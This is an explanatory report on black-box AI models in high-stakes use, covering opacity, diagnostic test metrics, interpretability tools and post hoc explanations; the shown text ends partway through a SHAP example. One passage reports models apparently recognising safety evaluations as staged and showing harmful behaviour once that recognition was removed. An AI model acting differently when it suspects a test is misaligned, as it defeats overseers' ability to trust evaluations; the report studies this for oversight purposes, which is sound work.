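# Black-box AI models in high-stakes use: why their capabilities and limitations must be known

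## What does it mean to call an AI model a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings the people who rely on it do not understand. Engineers adopted the phrase around the Second World War, when radar laboratories put amplifiers and filters into closed cases and colleagues worked with each case by what went in and what came out, although they could easily have opened it. In artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to a stronger property called opacity. The people who built an AI model can inspect every number inside it and follow every calculation, and still be unable to say in general why a given input leads to a given output.

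Most of today's capable models are opaque in this way. They include the image classifiers that read X-rays and the language models behind chatbots, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next word in text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Opacity becomes serious where an error can harm someone's health or take away their liberty or livelihood. Writers discuss medicine more than any other field. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that regulators have approved clinical AI systems at a rapidly rising rate over the past five to ten years, for uses including diagnosis, risk prediction and surgical decisions. They also note that some experts want black boxes banned from high-stakes decisions altogether. Whether such a ban makes sense depends on exactly what nobody knows about these models,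 and people use the phrase "black box" for several kinds of ignorance without distinguishing them.

### How training sets a network's parameters

A neural network is a long calculation. Its building block, called a unit, multiplies each input by some number, adds up the results and one more number, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output then becomes an input to units in the next layer. The multipliers and added numbers are the network's parameters, also called weights. Designers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how the units connect, but not the values of the parameters.

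Training does that. It starts from random values. A program feeds the network a small batch of examples for which the right answer is on record, and compares the network's outputs with those answers. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then computes the loss, a number that measures how far off the output was: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that went to the correct token. If the correct token got a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61; at 0.25 it would be 1.39. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step downhill:

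new value = old value − step size × slope

Then comes the next batch, and so on through an enormous quantity of data.

Nobody writes down a rule for the task itself. The designers know the architecture, the loss and the updating procedure, much as a breeder knows which animals she paired and what she selected for but not which genes changed. The trained model can therefore behave in ways that surprise them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), an article on the global politics of AI governance, mentions image models that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Presumably the training pictures of wolves often had snow in them, and the models learned to use the snow because doing so lowered the loss.

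### A score that a doctor can read, and a network that nobody can

It helps to have a readable model to compare with. Here is an invented score for the risk that a patient has some infection:

log-odds = −3 + 1.2 × (fever) + 0.8 × (over 65)

Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it does not. The odds are the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The probability of infection is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A feverish patient over 65 has log-odds of −1, a risk of about 27%. Without the fever, the log-odds fall to −2.2 and the risk to about 10%. A feverish patient who is 65 or younger has a risk of about 14%, and a patient with neither factor has a risk of about 5%.

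Every number here has a meaning. The −3 sets the risk for a younger patient without fever. The 1.2 means that fever multiplies the odds by about 3.3 (e to the power 1.2), whatever the patient's age. A doctor who thinks fever should count for less can dispute the 1.2. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as whether the patient's immune system is weak. If the patient asks why his risk is 27%, she can explain fully how the score produced that figure.

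In a large network, every step is still arithmetic that a computer can carry out and print, but the individual parameters no longer have a clear meaning. A parameter in the middle of the network multiplies the output of one unit, which already combines hundreds of other outputs, and the next unit combines the result with hundreds more. Raising that parameter a little might raise the estimated risk for one patient, lower it for another and make no difference to a third. Even its position in the list is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. The largest current models, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Reading out a hundred billion of them at one per second would take more than 3,000 years.

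A model remains a black box even when its weights are published. Some developers do publish them, which usefully lets outsiders run, test and modify the model. But those outsiders, like the developer, have a complete record of the model's calculations without knowing what those calculations mean. Researchers are trying to find an explanation by studying the internal workings of trained networks, so far with partial success.

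### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Hatherley and colleagues list three reasons why someone may be unable to understand a system: intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model. This division goes back to a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. The three reasons call for different remedies.

When a model is a black box because of secrecy, someone understands it but won't let others inspect it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on opacity in scientific uses of machine learning, cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of a score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect the score because it is proprietary, though its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to understand. The infection score above would become this kind of black box if a company sold it and hid the three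 numbers, and disclosing them would immediately fix the problem.

Publishing a model's formula does not help a reader who doesn't know what a logarithm is, even if a statistician would find the formula trivial. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, follow Burrell in stressing that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. The remedy in this case is to teach the reader or have a colleague explain the formula.

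Even when a system is open and the reader is an expert, complexity can make it a black box, whether or not it is a neural network. If the infection score had two million factors instead of two, an expert could still look up any one of them and say what it meant. But a particular patient's result would be the sum of thousands of small contributions, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. A deep network is even harder to understand because its individual numbers don't make sense on their own.

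A hospital that buys a proprietary network from a vendor often faces all of these at once, and can easily accept one as an excuse for another. The network may be too complex for anyone to explain how it works, but that doesn't justify the vendor's withholding a description of the training data or the results of its tests.

### Opaque in practice or in principle?

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition that predates today's AI systems and concerns computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys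 argues that most simulations are too fast and complex for people to retrace or grasp in practice, even in teams. He rejects the reply that one could in principle work everything out by hand, calling it a philosophical fantasy.

A trained network is more opaque than his case. The people who program a climate simulation know what each stage of the calculation is for because they wrote its equations or took them from physics. Nobody wrote the equivalent for a language model, so its developers don't start with that knowledge.

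Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition does not specify what the "relevant elements" are. If they are large pieces of a simulation, such as the state of the climate at each moment, there are few enough that a scientist can know something about all of them, so the simulation is not opaque. Single additions are far too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He is also writing about simulations, but his definition suits AI models better than Humphreys's because it allows one model to be more opaque than another, allows opacity to shrink as tools improve, and does not make understanding depend on knowing every multiplication.

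Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets, including language models, are opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but their grounds for the claim about principle are weaker. One is that the mathematics governing a system may not yet be known, which further research could change. Another is that the system set part of its own program without a human overseeing the process. That is true, but people might still be able to work out afterwards what the resulting parameters do. Essential opacity in Humphreys's sense requires that the relevant knowledge be impossible to obtain, and the features Wood and Rebera list do not show this for neural networks in general. It seems safer to say that large models are very opaque now and that nobody knows how much of this is permanent.

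### Training opacity and inference opacity

A network can also be opaque in two different ways, a distinction Hatherley and colleagues take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A model has *inference opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input (inference means running a trained model). It has *training opacity* when experts cannot say how, in general, its parameters came out of its training data.

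Large neural networks are opaque in two respects: people can't follow how they turn an input into an output, and can't trace their parameter values back to the training data. Other models may be opaque in only one of these respects. Anyone can follow how a network with two parameters computes its output, but if the parameter values depend on the order of the training batches and nobody recorded that order, nobody can trace the values back to the data. Conversely, a model might consist of millions of simple frequencies, such as how often patients with a given feature had a disease. Each frequency can be traced by counting the records, but a prediction that combines all of them is more than a person can take in.

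*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between learning opacity and prediction opacity. It points out that prediction opacity gave rise to the field of explainable AI, while there is still no thorough analysis of where learning opacity comes from. Because what a network computes is a direct product of how it learned, progress on learning opacity would probably help with prediction opacity as well.

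In a hospital, inference opacity and training opacity matter at different times. Inference opacity matters when a doctor is seeing a patient. She may want to know the reason for a particular output, for instance why the model classed one skin lesion as malignant and another as benign, or she may want to understand the logic of the model as a whole. Hatherley and colleagues treat these as separate technical problems, and an answer to one need not answer the other. Training opacity matters when the supplier retrains the model. The outcome of training is sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples, so nobody can work out from a description of the new data how the new version will behave, and it has to be tested again. Wood and Rebera add that where developers retrain a system within weeks or months, the next version may replace it before anyone has finished a full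 review.

### Two things called transparency

So far, "understanding a model" has meant understanding its *mechanism*, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. People who ask for transparent AI often want to know instead which tasks the model handles, for which people and under what conditions, how often it fails, and where nobody has tested it. This report calls a tested account of these facts the model's *capability and limitation profile*. The word "transparency" can refer to knowledge of either the mechanism or the profile, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

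Knowing how something works is different from knowing how well it performs. Doctors know what dose of paracetamol relieves pain, how long the effect lasts and what quantity damages the liver, although pharmacologists still disagree about exactly how the drug relieves pain. The workings of an old glass thermometer are well understood, since the liquid simply expands as it warms and climbs the tube. But a particular thermometer may still read a degree too high, and someone would have to check it against a reliable one to find out, because understanding how liquids expand won't reveal the error.

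The infection score is a more extreme case than the thermometer. Its mechanism is very clear, but it has no profile of its capabilities and limitations because its numbers are made up. Meanwhile, a network whose outputs nobody can explain may have a long record of tests on patients from many hospitals.

The two kinds of knowledge help each other. Someone who knows how a system works can sometimes predict a failure in conditions that nobody has tried. For example, mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so nobody needs to run a trial to know that a mercury thermometer is useless below that temperature. People can rarely make such predictions about an opaque model. But Hatherley and colleagues argue that even when the mechanism is obscure, information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its output. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether such information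 is ever enough by itself. Humphreys notes a similar, long-standing dispute over whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output.

### How to measure what a model gets right

The basic numbers a profile needs come from ordinary medical testing. Suppose a hospital tries out a model on 1,000 patients, and a reliable laboratory test later shows that 100 of them have the disease and 900 do not.

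| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the model flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag (810 out of 900, also 90%). A doctor looking at an alert needs a different figure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill (90 out of 180, or 50%). Half the alerts are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, because healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one.

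The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anyone would also score 90% while missing every ill patient.

A yes-or-no alert usually depends on a risk estimate and a threshold. If the infection score triggers an alert at 20%, it flags only feverish patients over 65 (27%). At a threshold of 12%, it also flags younger patients with fever (14%). Lowering the threshold cannot reduce sensitivity or increase specificity, so a sensitivity figure is of little use without the specificity at the same threshold. The risk estimates themselves can also be wrong. A model is well *calibrated* if about 27% of the patients it gives a 27% risk turn out to have the condition.

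All of these figures depend on both the model and the patients it was tested on. A difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on is called a *distribution shift*. If the model from the table is used in a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 patients have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, it flags 18 of the ill patients and 98 of the healthy ones. Its positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 16%, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Other shifts lower the sensitivity or specificity too, for instance if the new clinic uses a different scanner or sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

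The husky in the snow is an example of this second kind of shift. A model that relies on snow to identify wolves does well as long as wolves appear in snow and dogs don't, and its test results will look excellent if the test pictures follow the same pattern. A readable score would have a line for snow, and someone might object to it before the score was used. A network has no such line, so someone has to find the dependence from outside, either by testing the model on pictures of dogs in snow or by using a tool such as a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. The reliability of heat maps is itself disputed.

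## How much of a capable model's inner working can be seen today?

Researchers can now find millions of recognisable concepts inside a large language model. They can also trace the main steps from question to answer for some short prompts, but not for most prompts, and even a successful trace leaves out much of the calculation. This field, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to reconstruct what a trained network computes internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) contrasts it with tools such as heat maps, which relate outputs to inputs without explaining the steps in between.

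### Why a single neuron is hard to read

One way to study a model's inner working is to examine its individual units, or neurons. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the results of this approach in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In the 2010s, researchers studying image networks found some neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a car. They could also see that the car neuron used input from wheel neurons to detect wheels under the car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons like these, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas.

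The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. In an invented example, a layer processes a patient's notes and has only two numbers to record three possible findings.

| Finding | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Rash | −0.5 | 0.87 |
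| Fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A first number of −0.5 could mean a rash or a fracture, but the pair of numbers identifies the finding because each finding has its own direction, like clock hands pointing at 12, 4 and 8. With thousands of numbers instead of two, a network can fit a huge set of directions that hardly overlap, which lets it store far more concepts than it has neurons.

This packing works only while few concepts are present at once. A patient with both a fever and a rash produces the sum of those two rows, (0.5, 0.87), and the two findings become harder to tell apart. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so the packing usually works in a language model. But a researcher who looks at one neuron at a time sees only a mixture of concepts.

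### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the list of numbers at some point in the model, called x, and rewrites it as a longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries of f are called *features*. It then tries to rebuild x from the features:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

rebuilt x = W_d f + b_d

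W_e and W_d are tables of multipliers, b_e and b_d are lists of added numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

In the example, let the rows of W_e be the three directions in the table and let the added numbers be zero. A patient with only a fever gives x = (1, 0). Multiplying W_e by x gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0), which correctly represents fever, no rash and no fracture. The decoder multiplies each feature by its direction and adds the results, which gives back exactly (1, 0).

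The patient with a fever and a rash gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). Those findings are right, but the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is only half of the original x.

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. Training finds them by the same downhill procedure that trained the model itself, with a loss that has two parts:

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the features)

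The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, discourages the use of many features. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 for the feverish patient and 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 for the patient with both findings. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than x has numbers could copy x perfectly using meaningless features. A larger λ gives a shorter, more readable list but a worse copy. Researchers choose λ, so the list of features depends on their choice as well as on the model.

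Some autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features per token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public autoencoders that have 32,768 features at a layer and keep the 16 highest-scoring ones at each token.

The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and write a label for what the passages have in common, or have another language model do it. The label is a guess until someone tests it by changing the feature and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

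It is also uncertain how far the features reflect the model rather than the sparse autoencoder used to find them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists several known defects of sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A broad feature may split into several narrower ones. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values can end up with different features, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single correct set.

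### What the lost part means

The part of a model's internal activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild matters for any claim to understand the model. Li found that public autoencoders left about 6% to 22% of the variance in activations unexplained on very small language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their largest version had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

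An autoencoder can copy numbers accurately through features whose labels are wrong or missing, so subtracting that figure from 100 does not show that researchers understand 78% of Haiku. Even a small remainder can be important, just as a translation of a drug leaflet that leaves out one word in a hundred may have left out the word "not".

If researchers find a feature for a concept and show that changing it alters the output, they have good evidence that the model uses something like that concept. Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the concept may be in the part of the model's activity that the features don't capture, or spread over several features whose labels don't mention it.

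### Tracing the steps from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic published two companion papers that try to show this with diagrams called *attribution graphs*: *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues).

The first step is to train a *transcoder*, which imitates a step of the model's calculation. It receives the same input as a block of neurons and is trained to produce the same output using sparse features, whereas a sparse autoencoder copies the numbers at one point in the model. Replacing the neurons with transcoder features throughout the model gives a readable stand-in called the *replacement model*, which had 30 million features for Haiku.

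The replacement model makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes* that supply exactly what is missing. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of a trace depends on something unexplained. The researchers also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how it moves information between words, without explaining the pattern.

Then they draw the graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight connecting it to the feature at its end. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that matter little to the answer, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Finally, people group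 the remaining features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The correct answer doesn't reveal whether the model worked out the state first and then the capital, or memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for the word "capital" and led to features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path to that answer.

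These findings describe the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked them against the real model by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

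Replacing Texas with California shows especially clearly that Haiku uses a real intermediate step for this prompt. If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital. The experiment doesn't show that Haiku answers every geography question this way, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs that may not generalise.

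### How often tracing works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave "satisfying" insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also describes the captured part of the computation as "a fraction", without giving a number, and says that people currently need a few hours to understand the traces for prompts of only tens of words.

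Tracing takes too long for routine use. Suppose a hospital wants to trace a model's work on 200 patient notes a day. At three hours per trace, this would take 600 hours a day, and patient notes are often far longer than the prompts in these studies. If the success rate stayed the same, about 150 of the 200 traces would be unsatisfactory.

*Circuit Tracing* also measures how closely the replacement model resembles the original. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token on 50% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text, because the researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. The outputs match completely once the researchers add error nodes for a particular prompt, but only because those nodes force them to.

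It matters more whether the two respond alike when someone interferes with them. Ameisen and colleagues changed internal activity in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. The discrepancies accumulated over further layers. Li identifies one possible cause in very small models. When someone switches off a feature, the autoencoder at the next layer usually picks a different set of features, but a standard graph assumes that the set stays the same. A corrected graph predicted the new features much better but was worse at predicting the model's own output in the one grammatical task that Li tested, which suggests that predicting the features and predicting the output are separate problems.

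Outsiders have been able to examine the method. Anthropic released software for tracing circuits in models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. These results make it less likely that attribution graphs are peculiar to one company's model, though Anthropic's researchers also took part.

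### Reading words that the model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper way to look inside. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal representations a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small nudge to the activity at one layer would change the words the model produces now or later. A single prompt would mix this general tendency with the details of that prompt, so they averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

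J = average of (change in final-layer activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

The activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, so J is a table of such ratios. Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a word gives a ranked list of words.

The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed words for arithmetic at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the model's internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

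The part of the model's activity that the lens can describe accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. Like the reconstruction error, this figure does not measure how much of the computation is understood, as a further experiment shows. The researchers split the representation of each concept into the part visible to the lens, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then tried to swap one concept for another by changing only one part, at equal strength. Changing the visible part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. A small share of the activity therefore largely determined which concept the model named, though some advantage was expected because the lens was designed to select representations linked to words.

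During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected that the situation was staged. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. These are the most interesting results for high-stakes users, because in such cases looking inside the model can reveal that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

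Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Anthropic invited outside commentary, published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He points out that it shows which concepts are present but reveals little about how the model computes them, which is what attribution graphs are for.

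### Same meaning, different reading

Doctors often reword the same finding, so a reading of a model's internals that changes with the wording is of little use to them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders on five small open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing a sentence. Their score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so a score of 1 means that the lists contain the same features.

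Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the score, at each model's worst layer, to between 0.27 and 0.70, which means roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 features remained. When another language model reworded the whole sentence, the scores fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or roughly 2 to 11 features. In the leading example, a sentence activates features about growing a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the main features to ones about workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them would let a dangerous request through.

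The interpretability tool may not be the cause, because a synonym can change what the model itself does, and a faithful tool should show that change. The older model GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of the single-synonym cases. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and their first experiment can't distinguish a fragile tool from a fragile model.

Their second approach can, at least in part, because it uses formal verification, which proves a statement for every point in a region instead of testing examples. The region covers the internal activity produced by many synonym versions of a sentence. The verifier looks for a limit, δ, on how much any value in the stand-in's output can differ from the corresponding value in the model, anywhere in the region. A small δ guarantees that the stand-in stays close to the model. On GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers until, in their view, it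 arguably no longer allowed meaningful interpretation. Attacks found large actual differences in those layers, so the result wasn't just an artefact of a cautious proof.

The paper's results are less pessimistic than its title. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with verification in mind cut the guaranteed gap by about 90%. Still, only two or three of the 20 leading features were certain to stay active under rewording, probably because GPT-2 is fragile. These results show that the usual checks, run on ordinary sentences, are too weak to support a safety decision, but they don't prove that interpretability is impossible.

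### How far can reverse-engineering go?

Amodei set the most ambitious target, writing in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the eventual tool to an MRI scan and says it would probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive and gaps in ability. He argues that progress has been quick, since a year earlier nobody could trace a model's steps in this way. Researchers had found only a few circuits (groups of features working together) by hand, but he expects them to automate the search for the millions that remain.

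The date is close, and the published tools are still some way from that target. Amodei's forecast was more cautious than his company's goal. He bet on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also acknowledges a commercial interest, as Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries where customers want explanations.

For decades, the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand the inside of a neural network. There is still a reasonable argument for that view, which is that there may be no short description to find. Two-digit addition is a good test because people know a simple procedure for it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found no such procedure. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others look up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combines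 these partial results into 95. In a smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on such sums. If adding two small numbers takes thousands of features, a complete account of how a model reads a medical history might be far too long for anyone to understand, even if it were correct.

Different models may arrive at similar mechanisms, an idea Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis. They say that without it, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, because researchers would have to start again with each network. Nanda's replication on Qwen gives the hypothesis some support, but he suspects that some of the finer details won't hold in other models.

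The addition example also gives some reason for hope, because most of the connections between its many features made sense once the researchers looked only at addition. Someone who needs to know whether a model relies on a patient's postcode doesn't need a complete account of the model. This is roughly the position of the pragmatists, who accept partial knowledge and judge a tool by whether it helps with a particular job. Amodei describes an exercise that supports them. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded made productive use of interpretability tools.

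Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic programmes as two of six orientations in the field. In their survey, they ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Pragmatists are particularly exposed to this risk, since a plausible partial account can look complete.

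On present evidence, the pragmatists have the stronger case. Partial tools have revealed real mechanisms and helped researchers find planted flaws. Researchers have not yet produced a complete account, but nobody has shown that it is impossible. Much of the disagreement is about how much automation can achieve, which more research could settle.

### Can any method certify that a failure is absent?

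A hospital buying a model to read X-rays might want proof that its answers don't depend on which scanner took the picture. Interpretability could help show that they do depend on it, because a researcher might find a feature in the model for the scanner's make, change it, and see the diagnosis change. That would be a good reason not to buy the model, even if the rest of its workings remained unexplained.

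Proving the dependence is absent is much harder. The researcher would need a stand-in that matches the model on every image it will be given, and would have to account for the error nodes and the attention pattern. She would also need to know every form the dependence could take, since it could be spread across many features whose labels don't mention scanners. No existing method provides all this for a capable model. Nanda says "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar", referring to the standard of reliably flagging everything important.

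Formal verification comes closest in aim, because it proves that something never happens within a region of inputs. But the verifiers that Ladner and Althoff use can't yet handle a whole language model, so they check one layer at a time, around particular sentences. Even a perfect result would show only that the stand-in behaves like the model, so if the model misdiagnoses pneumonia, the stand-in would too.

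Reaching Amodei's 2027 goal would not amount to certification either, because a tool that detects most problems may still miss the one that matters to a particular buyer, such as a hospital. Suppose a model has ten flaws and a tool has an independent 80% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The hospital would also need to know the tool's detection rate to interpret a clean result. Exercises with planted flaws can give an estimate, but flaws that arise naturally in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

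Amodei argued against legally obliging companies to carry out such scans at this stage. He wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

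## Can an explanation given after the fact, or by the model itself, be believed?

Tracing a model's internal steps takes hours per case and often fails, so a doctor who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer usually gets an explanation made by a quicker method. For an X-ray, this may be a heat map laid over the image. For a risk score, it may be a list of the findings that counted most. Both are *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. They approximate the model without reproducing its calculation. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer.

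Any of these explanations may misdescribe the model, or describe it correctly and still lead the doctor to a worse decision. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly in separate experiments.

### How saliency maps and LIME work

*Saliency map* is the technical name for a heat map of this sort. The simplest kind uses the same calculus as training, but computes a slope for each pixel of the picture instead of each parameter:

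importance of a pixel = change in the diagnosis score ÷ small change in that pixel

Pixels with steep slopes appear bright. A variant called Grad-CAM computes the slopes at a late layer of the network, where each number covers a patch of the picture, so its maps show broad blobs. Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative slopes on the way back through the network and produces crisp outlines.

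LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a prediction from a patient's notes, the program makes thousands of copies of the notes with words deleted at random and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a short weighted sum, much like the infection score with its two factors, that gives nearly the same outputs as the model on those copies. The best sum is the one that minimises

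total of: closeness of the copy to the original × (model's output − short sum's output)²

with a cap on how many words the sum may use. In the paper's illustration a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

The short sum only has to match the model near this one patient. If the model behaves too irregularly even there, no weighted sum will fit, although the program can measure the misfit on its copies and report it. LIME also can't attribute a prediction to anything it can't delete. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, which no patch of the photograph explains.

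Still, in one test, LIME revealed a real fault. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94% on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. This is the same kind of fault as the husky in the snow. The person who found it had time to examine the model before anyone used it, a much easier position than a doctor's in a busy clinic.

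### Dividing a risk with SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the patient's findings as the players and the predicted risk as the winnings.

Take an invented model that predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither of two findings, 20% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 50% with both. A patient has both. How much of the extra 40 points is due to A? That depends on the order in which someone adds the findings. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, which is 10 points, and B then adds the other 30. If B comes first, it adds nothing, and A then raises the risk from 10% to 50%, or 40 points. The Shapley value is the average over the orders:

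credit for A = (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points

credit for B = (30 + 0) ÷ 2 = 15 points

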